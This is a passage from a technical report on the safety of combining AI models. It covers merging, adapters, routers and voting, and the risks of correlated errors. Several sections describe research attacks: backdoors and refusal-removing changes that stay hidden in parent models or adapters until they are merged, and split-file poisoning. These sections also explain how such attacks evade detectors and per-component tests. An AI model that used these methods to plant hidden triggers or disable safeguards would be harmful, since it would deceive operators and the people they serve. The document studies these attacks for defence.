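| Average for unrelated models, in the developers' own tests | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average for unrelated models, in the other team's test | 0.75 | No result |

AttnDiff's scores look stronger, but their value depends on how unrelated models score. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, only 28.6% of unrelated pairs scored below 0.5 with AttnDiff, while all of them did with TrFP. Part of the gap may be because Tang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, with different models and their own prompt pairs.

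Zhang and colleagues' figures also conflict with each other. They tested FuseLLM-7B, whose developers trained Llama 2 to imitate the combined predictions of several models. Its AttnDiff similarity score was 0.996 with Llama 2 and 0.785 with MPT-7B, one of the models it imitated. The score is the cosine of an angle, so on the same prompts Llama 2 and MPT-7B would have to score at least 0.73 with each other. Zhang and colleagues report 0.22. Unless they used different prompts or settings, at least one of these numbers must be wrong. And if unrelated models average 0.75, then 0.785 is hardly evidence of a connection.

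Even a reliable score of this kind would not show which models were merged or in what shares. In the three-weight example, the merged model has a cosine of 0.9999 with the base, 0.9997 with parent 1 and 0.9996 with parent 2. The base scores highest although its share is the smallest, at 0.2. All three scores are high because the models have so much in common, and a sibling left out of the merge could score just as high. Similarly, AttnDiff's 0.9996 for Abel-7B-002 doesn't mean that Abel contributed more than the other two parents.

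Planted fingerprints have the same limit, although they can show more convincingly that a particular model is in the mixture. In one of Yamabe and colleagues' three-model merges, WizardMath's secret prompt worked every time when the model's share was 45% or 33%, and 93% of the time when it was 10%.

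## Do components that are safe alone stay safe when combined?

Most evidence about the safety of a multi-model system comes from tests of its parts. Suppliers test their own models, and hosting sites scan uploads one at a time. These tests alone don't show that the combined system is safe, though the operator infers that it is because every component passed. That inference needs at least one more premise, and for merged models even that isn't enough.

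### The missing premise

Suppose a tester checks component f₁ on a set of inputs D₁ and finds that its outputs always fall in an acceptable set G₁. A tester does the same for f₂ with D₂ and G₂. In a pipeline, the second component receives whatever the first one produces, so the final output f₂(f₁(x)) is sure to be acceptable only if

G₁ ⊆ D₂

In words, every output that the first component may produce has to be an input for which someone checked the second.

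In the example service, C's supplier might have tested C only on passages without home addresses and found that it never gave one out. If the company's documents include a staff list with home addresses, the search index can return the list and C can copy an address from it. Both components behave as they did in their tests, but nobody tested C on such a list.

Engineers can write this premise down as an assume-guarantee contract. The contract promises that if a component's input meets the stated assumption, its output will meet the stated guarantee. Contracts for retrieval and answering could look like this:

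| Stage | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A question without a home address | The same question and up to five passages, all without home addresses |
| Answer model | A question and up to five passages, all without home addresses | An answer without a home address |

The first stage's guarantee implies the second stage's assumption, so the operator can conclude that if a question contains no address, the answer won't either. The operator can also replace either stage without retesting the other, as long as the new component meets the same contract. If retrieval guaranteed only "up to five passages", a reviewer could see from the contracts alone that this doesn't imply the second stage's assumption.

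Such contracts are hard to write for language models because the assumption has to describe a set of texts. A program can check a passage's length exactly and detect addresses fairly well. But an operator would also like to assume that no passage contains wording that misleads the answer model, and nobody knows how to define such wording precisely enough for a program to check.

The guarantees are also only statistical. Suppose retrieval lets an address through for 1% of questions, and the answer model reveals one for 2% of the inputs that meet its assumption. The pipeline then fails on at most 3% of questions. This limit holds only if users ask the same mix of questions as the testers did, and an attacker would look for questions that make the pipeline fail.

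If a router sends each question to one of models A, B and C, and each model reveals an address on a different 1% of questions, the service's failure rate can be anywhere from 0% to 3%. It is 0% if the router never sends a question to a model that fails on it, and 3% if every question that one of the models fails on goes to that model. The operator can't work out the actual rate by testing the three models separately.

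Contracts work best where the operator can enforce them. For example, a filter that deletes addresses from the passages makes the answer model's assumption true, to the extent that the filter works.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

Some properties can fail even when every component stays within its tested range. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show this for fairness in *Fairness Under Composition*. They use a definition under which similar people must have similar chances of an outcome:

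|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ d(u, v)

Here p is each person's chance of the outcome, and d measures how much people u and v differ in ways that matter for the task.

In an example with invented numbers, a website has room for one advert. Visitors u and v are equally qualified for a job, so d is 0 for the job advert, and its classifier selects each of them with probability 0.5. Visitor v has a new baby and u doesn't, so d is 0.6 for a pram advert, whose classifier selects u with probability 0.2 and v with probability 0.8. Both classifiers are fair by the definition.

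The pram shop pays more, so its advert wins whenever both classifiers select the same visitor. If the two choices are independent, u sees the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and v sees it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Two equally qualified people therefore have very different chances of hearing about the job. An auditor who examined only the job classifier would find nothing wrong with it.

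Dwork and Ilvento also show that unfair components can form a fair system when combined carefully. Fairness therefore has to be measured on the outcomes people receive.

### One tainted parent

An assume-guarantee contract can't cover a merged model, because the tester checked only the parent models and not the new weights. To infer that the merged model is safe, one would have to know that merging safe models always produces a safe model.

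Researchers began with the easier case of a parent that is already dangerous. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied image classifiers with a backdoor triggered by a secret pattern in the picture. Existing backdoors mostly failed after merging, with success rates below 20%, because merging scales down each parent's changes. A backdoor designed for merging succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker supplied only one parent.

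The damage can also spread to tasks that the attacker's model was never trained for. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the attacker contributes a classifier for everyday objects. The merged model, which got its ability to read road signs from an honest contributor's model, then mistakes a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of spread in a merge of two tainted image classifiers with four clean ones. Even with the best existing merging method, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on the tainted parents' tasks and more than 35% of the time across all six. It also affected house-number reading, a task from a clean parent.

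Averaging can still defend against cruder backdoors. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging a suspect model with several others from public sites, on the hypothesis that a backdoor in only one of them will weaken. The low success rates of the older attacks in *BadMerging* support this. But the operator can't tell in advance whether an attacker designed the backdoor to survive merging, as MERGEPRINT does with an owner's fingerprint.

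These experiments don't yet refute the operator's inference, because a good enough test would have caught the tainted parent. The later attacks are more troubling because the parents themselves behave well.

### Parents that behave well until merged

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built sets of parent models whose backdoor works only after merging. They tested image classifiers, text classifiers and language models on 12 datasets. The secret trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than chance before merging, but nearly every time afterward. Detection tools failed to find the backdoor in the parents, even when given extensive information about the attack.

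According to Wang and colleagues' conference slides, the backdoor also survived changes to the merging settings, as long as the merged model still performed its normal tasks. An operator therefore couldn't expect to remove it by adjusting the shares without making the model worse.

Wang and colleagues' attack works only if the attacker supplies every model being merged. An operator who merges models from unconnected developers would avoid it, but developers who seem unconnected may be one attacker publishing under several names.

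Language models raise a further concern, because an attacker can aim to make them answer requests they should refuse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models so that merging would remove this refusal behaviour. Their attack needs no secret trigger. They measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set:

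| Harmful answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parents | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.0% and 1.9% | 25.0% and 21.9% |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Altered parents | 26.3% and 29.0% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 23.1% and 26.2% |
| Merge of the altered parents | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Li and colleagues describe the altered parents as about as safe as the originals. Their figures support this for Mistral, but both Llama 2 parents and one of the Llama 3 parents gave harmful answers over 20 percentage points more often than before, so a comparison with the original models would have exposed them. The alterations also lowered every parent's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 5 and 16 points, which could have made a careful operator suspicious.

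The rates for the merged models are also best-case results for the attack, because Li and colleagues searched for the merging settings that gave the most harmful answers. The attack weakened when one parent dominated, and the rate fell to 46.9% when one of the Mistral parents had a 90% share. For Llama 3, the rate was 20% when the merge applied only 0.4 of the combined update, compared with about 81% for the full update.

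### When one altered parent is enough

The newest of these attacks requires control of only one parent model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a model advertised as specialising in safety. On its own, this model refuses harmful requests, with or without the secret trigger. After someone merges it with other fine-tunes of the same base model, the trigger makes the merged model comply. The attacker doesn't need to know which other models or which merging method the operator will use.

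Chen and colleagues report that the attack works across several model architectures and merging methods, and that it resists existing detection tools. Other researchers have had little time to check this. Many models could be exposed, since Hugging Face already hosts more than 160 merged models descended from one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Their explanation is geometric. The weights that give a model that refuses harmful requests form a safe region. The altered parent lies just inside the edge of this region, and merging pushes it across. Suppose a model has a single weight, the base is at 0, and any value up to 1.00 is safe. The altered parent is at 0.95 and an honest parent is at 0.10, so both are safe. Adding both updates to the base in full gives 1.05, which is unsafe.

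A plain average of these two parents would be 0.525, well within the safe region. But averaging two safe models is guaranteed to give a safe model only if the straight line between any two points in the safe region stays inside it. With billions of weights, there is no reason to expect that, and the average of two safe models can be unsafe.

Chen and colleagues prove that such a parent exists, but their proof assumes that some merge can push a model across the edge, so it can't show how often honest merges go wrong. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model that close to the edge by accident. Li and colleagues' results for unaltered parents fit this argument, since the merged model was about as safe as its parents in all three families.

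### Adapters that are harmful only together

Users often add several adapters to one base model, such as one for writing style and one for mathematics. In the single-author preprint *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) created two such adapters that each seem safe and useful alone but together disable the model's refusals. Like Li and colleagues' attack, this one needs no secret trigger.

On AdvBench, neither adapter led to any harmful answers when used alone. With both, between 80% and 100% of the answers were harmful, depending on the base model and on which of two programs judged the answers. The adapters' training used other requests from the same test set, so HarmBench, a separate and harder set, is a better test of whether the effect generalises. These are its results according to the stricter of the two judging programs, meaning the one that counted fewer answers as harmful:

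| Base model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

A hosting site that tested these adapters separately would have little reason to reject them. On Llama 3, each adapter alone made the model safer. The style adapter also worked as advertised, and general knowledge scores barely changed. Ding tried a tool for detecting unsafe adapters, which compares their weights with a "safety direction". The two adapters' scores mostly fell between those of a harmless adapter and an openly harmful one, which were themselves close together.

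To check that the effect came from this particular pair, Ding combined each adapter with a programming adapter made with no bad intent. The rates of harmful answers were 16.4% and 4.3%, far below the 60.5% for the original pair. But the programming adapter alone raised the rate from 5.6% to 16.0%, so operators have reason to retest refusals even if they trust every supplier.

The studies differ in what the attacker has to control and in what a tester could see:

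| Study | What the attacker supplies | Needs a secret trigger | Could ordinary harmful requests reveal it after combining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All the parents | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Both parents | No | Yes |
| Ding | Both adapters | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | One parent | Yes | No |

### How far the defences go

Yang and colleagues' defence is meant to find the weights that carry a backdoor and reset them to their values in the base model. It requires no knowledge of which parent is tainted or what the trigger looks like. Compared with other merging methods, it lowers the backdoor's success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. If a backdoor worked 70% of the time, the largest of these reductions would still leave it working 60% of the time.

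*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that can weaken a backdoor in a merged model. The defender trains a simple backdoor of their own, such as one triggered by a white square, works out how it changed the weights, and subtracts that change from the merged model. This can work because the strongest attacks on merging exploit weaknesses already present in the base model, and so tend to change the weights in similar ways. The paper reports that the defence works even when the defender knows nothing about the attack.

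It may not work against other kinds of backdoor, and both defences were developed on image classifiers. If a language model no longer refuses harmful requests, even without a trigger, there may be no backdoor to subtract.

*BadTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences against backdoors designed to survive both adding and subtracting a parent's changes, and none protected the merged model well. The two defences designed specifically for this kind of arithmetic failed mainly because they severely reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Even subtracting a parent's changes to remove an unwanted behaviour can therefore introduce a backdoor.

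Li and colleagues tried another defence, which considers safety when choosing how much each parent model contributes to the merge. When they applied it to their altered models, it gave nearly all the weight to one parent. They count this as a failure because the result is no longer a useful merge. For an operator, it would still be better than an unsafe merge, and the lopsided weights could serve as a warning.

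### Files that act together

The interacting parts can be ordinary files rather than models. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, an August 2026 study, leaves the model untouched and alters two of the files around it. One is a wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and formats answers, and the other holds settings that the wrapper reads. Neither altered file changes the answers on its own, but when both are present, the wrapper alters what the user sees.

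The study compares this with simpler versions that keep the whole hidden condition in one file, where an inspector can easily find the condition by reading it. When the condition is split across two files, the inspector has to work out how they interact, which scanners that read one file at a time don't do.

The experiments tested harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer, on 15 language and vision models. On the five models in the main comparison, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs. It still appeared in 68% to 82% when the defense was scanning the settings, scanning the wrapper, filtering suspicious output or signing only some of the files. Signing all the files blocks the attack, provided the operator compares them with a clean signed release.

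Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. The success rate fell even when the signature didn't cover the wrapper, although such a signature shouldn't affect what the wrapper does. The study attributes such variation to how the tests displayed and read the answers. The demonstration also depends on a secret value in the environment where the service runs, and an attacker who can only publish files would need some way to put it there. The main lesson for the example service is still that testing A, B and C without the operator's prompts, settings and formatting scripts leaves out files that can change every answer.

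### Traits that pass through harmless data

Developers also combine models by training one on another's answers, which makes the training data the component to check. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where inspecting the data doesn't help. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and used them to fine-tune a student that started from the same base model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

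The numbers had no visible connection with owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that the signal isn't a hidden message that any model could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The student can then pick up the teacher's other traits.

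In the example service, A and B both descend from X. If the operator fine-tuned B on A's answers, B might pick up one of A's faults even if a reviewer had found every answer harmless. The same answers should be less risky as training data for C, which came from a separate training run. A record of the models' ancestry can therefore help the operator decide which training data needs extra caution. The operator should also run B's safety tests after the fine-tuning, even if the data looks clean.

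### Which checks to repeat

Some checks on a component remain valid after assembly. A file's digest doesn't change because another model runs beside it, and neither does the identity of whoever signed it. Checks on behaviour are different:

| Check | What to test after assembly |
|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Every merged model and every set of adapters, at the shares and strengths in use |
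| Leaks of private information | The full service, with its real documents and filters |
| Fairness | The outcomes that users receive, after all competing choices |
| Backdoors | The parents before merging and the merged model afterwards |
| Output format | Each pair of stages where one reads the other's output |

Results differed widely between settings in Li and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that a merged system needs new tests when the merging proportions change, just as it does when a part changes.

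A site that hosts adapters can't run such tests on every combination its users might make. Twenty adapters form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more in total. Each combination could need several tests because users can apply adapters at different strengths. Ding considers a site with 10,000 adapters, which form almost 50 million pairs. At one minute per pair, a single machine would need about 95 years to test them all.

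A good result from loading all 20 adapters at once wouldn't show that every pair is safe. Some adapters could weaken the effects of others, just as parent models without a backdoor can weaken one that another parent brings to a merge.

An operator has a much easier task than a hosting site, because the operator only has to test the combinations its service runs. It can list the permitted combinations, test each one and pin them in the lockfile. A service with five permitted sets of adapters would need five rounds of tests, however many adapters exist elsewhere. These tests should catch problems like those Ding reported, which show up under ordinary harmful requests.

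Testing the merged model won't reliably catch a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and the model may pass every test that doesn't contain the right sequence. Chen and colleagues recommend auditing models both before and after merging, but the audit tools have performed poorly against backdoors of this kind. The decision to use a parent model therefore depends heavily on whether the operator trusts whoever trained it.

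## When do several models count as independent?

An operator may send a question to several models so that one can correct another's mistake. How much this helps depends on whether the models go wrong on the same questions. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the service returns the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, so that one model's error doesn't make another's any more likely, the chance that at least two are wrong is

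3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

and voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose that something the models have in common makes all three fail on 5% of questions. Each model's total error is still 10%, so each must fail on about 5.3% of the remaining questions. If those other errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 0.058

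or about 5.8%. Adding more models of the same kind makes the difference larger:

| Models voting | Error of the vote if errors are independent | Error of the vote with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

With the shared cause, the error can't fall below 5%, because extra votes don't help on questions where every model fails. Testing the models one at a time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since each model scores 90% in both.

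### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

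Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst succeeded 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, when independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two test cases, eight programs failed.

Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately get the same parts wrong.

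Knight and Leveson also warn that the result comes from one small program and doesn't show that N-version programming is useless. A vote can still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that parts of the criticism were inaccurate. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the idea now that language models have made programs cheap to write. But if one model writes every version, the versions have a single author, which the 1986 experiment deliberately avoided.

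### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors in more than 350 language models. It used their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one of them Stanford's HELM, and checked whether two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong option.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
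|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose among the wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Models can easily agree more often than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the agreement, since good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they have fewer real errors.

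Kim and colleagues then estimated which features are associated with high agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. By their estimates, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. An operator who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

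These features explained only 34% of the variation on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, and some pairs of models agreed surprisingly often. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. A weight test for shared origin could help settle whether they are, but it requires access to both models' weights.

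Shared mistakes also mislead a model that judges others. If the judge would have chosen the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. When Kim and colleagues used accurate models as judges, each one overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. The judge in the example service came from a separate training run, but it could still share mistakes with A, B and C.

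In another experiment, 20 simulated employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, but they didn't get 20 independent assessments.

### The co-failure ceiling

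A vote needs most of its members to be right. A router or judge needs only one right answer, provided that it picks that one. Chen's single-author preprint of June 2026 gives a limit for all such rules. It depends on the co-failure rate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. If a rule always returns one of the members' answers, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

because on the questions in β it has no correct answer to return. The most it can gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β.

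Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6% of the problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2%. Choosing among the models' answers could therefore solve at most 94.8%, which is 11.2 points more than the best model alone. An operator can calculate this limit before building a router by grading each model's answers to the same set of questions.

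Getting close to the ceiling is hard in practice. On a mix of easier tests, a perfect selector among 15 models would have gained 4.4 points over the best one. A trained router gained 0.5, which could have been chance, and when Chen used a language model as the router, it chose the same model every time. Majority votes did worse. Across all 455 possible groups of three, the vote scored on average 2 points below the group's best member on the easier mix and 10 points below on a harder test, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Diversity did help when the models were similarly accurate. Three different models then beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

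The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer. Suppose a problem has two steps, and one model gets only the first right while another gets only the second right. Both reach the wrong result, but a third model could read both attempts and combine the correct steps. The judge in the example service only picks an answer, so the ceiling applies. If the operator let the judge write its own answers, the service could exceed the ceiling, but the judge could also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

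### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

Developers often measure diversity by the average pairwise error correlation, ρ. For two models with the same error rate, ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. In the opening example with the shared cause, ρ is about 0.47. For two models, ρ and the individual error rates are enough to calculate β, but Chen uses a standard argument to show that they are not enough for three.

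Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with 1 marking a wrong answer and 0 a right one. Their answers can form eight patterns. In one case, only the four patterns with an odd number of errors occur, and in the other, only the four with an even number do. In each case, the four patterns are equally likely.

| Possible patterns | Each model wrong | Any given pair both wrong | All three wrong (β) | Majority wrong |
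|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 010, 001, 111 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 000, 110, 101, 011 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

In both cases, each model is wrong in two of the four patterns, and any two models are both wrong in exactly one. Independence would also give ½ × ½ = ¼, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is ¼ in the odd case and 0 in the even case, so no formula based only on error rates and pairwise correlations can give both values.

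The last column shows that a low β doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote either. In the even case, at least one model is always right, so a perfect selector would never fail, but the majority is wrong three quarters of the time. An operator therefore has to test the models together with the rule that combines them.

### The gap in real models

Chen also found that pairwise correlations underestimated β for the 67 models on MATH-500. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, to the errors of every pair and used it to predict how often all the models would fail together. The predicted rate was 0.023, but the measured rate was 0.052.

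The measured rate is based on 17 questions out of 330, compared with a prediction of about eight. The 95% interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The result also depends on how correlation is measured. An earlier version of the analysis used a cruder measure, which made the actual rate look 32 times as high as predicted, instead of a little over twice. A wrong answer key or a grading program that misread some answers could also add to the count, though 17 questions are few enough to check by hand.

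The format of the questions matters a lot. Chen tested 18 models on 79 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test. When the models could choose from a list of options, at least one of them got each question right. When they had to write their own answers, all 18 failed on ten of the questions. Lucky guesses explain part of this difference. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. A multiple-choice test can therefore make β look too low for a service like the example, where the models write free answers. The count of ten is uncertain because five language models judged the free answers. It would have been 3 if one judge's approval had been enough, and 19 if all five had needed to approve.

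### Votes that resist poisoned data

An attacker can create a shared cause deliberately by planting false examples in the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how many votes each planted example can affect:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, using only the content of that example.
2. The developer trains k models, each on a different group.
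3. All k models classify the input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting one example changes only one group, and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The result therefore can't change after any number of insertions and deletions up to

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

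For example, suppose 50 models classify a photo of a road sign. "Stop" gets 34 votes, "yield" gets 12, other signs get four, and "yield" would win a tie. Then r = ⌊21/2⌋ = 10. After ten switched votes, "stop" still wins by 24 to 22, but an eleventh would produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee covers up to five altered examples.

This guarantee, or certificate, doesn't require independent errors, so it can hold even when all 50 models misread the same blurry sign. It only rules out that a limited number of planted examples changed the answer, so the answer may still be wrong. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger works only because of poisoned training data. Training has to be repeatable, because otherwise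 the models trained on untouched groups could change too. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each group and fix the random seed.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi divided CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, into 50 groups. The vote was right on 70.2% of test images. For at least half of the test images, it was right and had a certificate against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and the number of insertions or deletions certified for at least half of the images fell to five. More groups allow larger certificates in principle, up to half the number of models, but the models are weaker and agree less often.

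*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the method somewhat, getting larger certificates by using each example to train several models in a fixed pattern. There may not be much more to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient training method.

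### What a shared component does to the certificate

Developers can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by letting the models share a pretrained component. Levine and Feizi tried this in a second method, where one network learns from all the training images, without their labels, to turn an image into a useful list of numbers. Each of the 50 classifiers then learns from these numbers and the labels in its own group. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 90.9%.

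The certificate also grew from nine changes to 25, but it now covers only changed labels and assumes that nobody tampered with the images. An altered image could change the shared network and, through it, all 50 votes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) still relies on trustworthy images, but it calculates exactly how many changed labels such a vote can withstand, where earlier methods gave only a lower bound.

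The same problem arises if someone fine-tunes 50 copies of model X on separate groups of data. The certificate covers poisoning in the fine-tuning data but not in the data used to train X itself. A valid signature on X doesn't rule out poisoning in that earlier data.

The operator can state openly that the certificate assumes a trustworthy X, or can count X as a component that controls several votes. If each base model has at most s descendants in the vote, an attacker who corrupts q base models can switch up to qs votes. The result is safe if

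n₁ − n₂ − t ≥ 2qs

Suppose the 50 road-sign models came from five base models, ten from each. The left side must be 20 for the result to survive one corrupted base model and 40 for it to survive two. It is 21, so the result survives only one. This assumes that the five base models share no training data that an attacker could have poisoned.

### Voting on text

The preprint *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends these certificates to language models that vote on each token. Text is harder to certify because one changed token affects all the later ones. What the attacker changes the text into also matters more, so the paper separates stability, where the attacker can't change the text at all, from validity, where the attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

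For example, suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a command, with 12 votes for "check", seven for "send" and one for "delete". An attacker who can switch one vote with each planted example needs three examples to change "check" to "send". Changing it to "delete" takes seven, because "delete" has to overtake both other words.

Ghitu and Wicker report certificates that an AI agent's use of tools remains valid when an attacker has altered up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with real backdoors, splitting the data among several models and having them vote reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But every model has to run for each token, which causes a delay that Ghitu and Wicker describe as an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. If the models all start from one pretrained model, the certificate doesn't cover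 that model's training data.

Operators can instead let the models vote on complete answers, but they have to decide which answers count as the same. Three honest models might write "I don't know", "The documents don't say" and "No information found", while two compromised models repeat one false sentence. If the software compares exact wording, the false sentence wins with two votes. *SMSR* (2026), a preprint on poisoned memory in AI agents, tested this problem on a small scale with repeated runs. The attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the software compared wording, but 13.3% when it first grouped the same answers by verdict.

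### Counting the votes of A, B and C

Suppose the operator of the example service replaces the judge with a majority vote among A, B and C. Models A and B both descend from X, so a fault inherited from X can lead both to give the same wrong answer and outvote C. Even if the vote is unanimous, a corrupted X could have decided the result, because the gap between the top two answers is only three votes and protection against a component that controls two votes requires a gap of at least four. A unanimous vote does protect against an attack that reaches only one model, such as poisoned data in B's own fine-tuning.

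Agreement between A and B is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and A and B are both wrong on 7%. They then agree on 94% of questions, and 7.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If C's errors are independent of A's, A and C agree on 82% of questions, and only 1.2% of their shared answers are wrong.

In practice, C will probably share some errors with A. Chen found that models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.46 on the easier mix of tests, compared with 0.53 for models from the same provider. On a harder test, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. Closely related models can make much more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' HELM data, the text-only Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama 3.2 that can process images chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

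Models A, B and C also share a source of error unrelated to their ancestry, because the service gives all three the same retrieved passages. If the search index returns the wrong passages, all three may give the same wrong answer.

### What lineage and joint tests can reveal

The lineage record can reveal a shared weakness before it causes any errors. If A and B are both derived from X, and X contains a backdoor with a secret trigger, they could both inherit it, and ordinary test questions wouldn't expose it. The record can't show how often A and B will fail together, because that also depends on their later training and on what users ask.

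To measure this, the operator has to give all three models the same questions, with the passages they would receive in the service, and record which models fail on each question. A small test can be enough to find a large shared cause. In the opening example, all three models would be wrong on about one question in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but on about 50 in 1,000 with the shared cause. A joint test also detects shared errors that the lineage record wouldn't explain, such as those from similar training text or hard questions.

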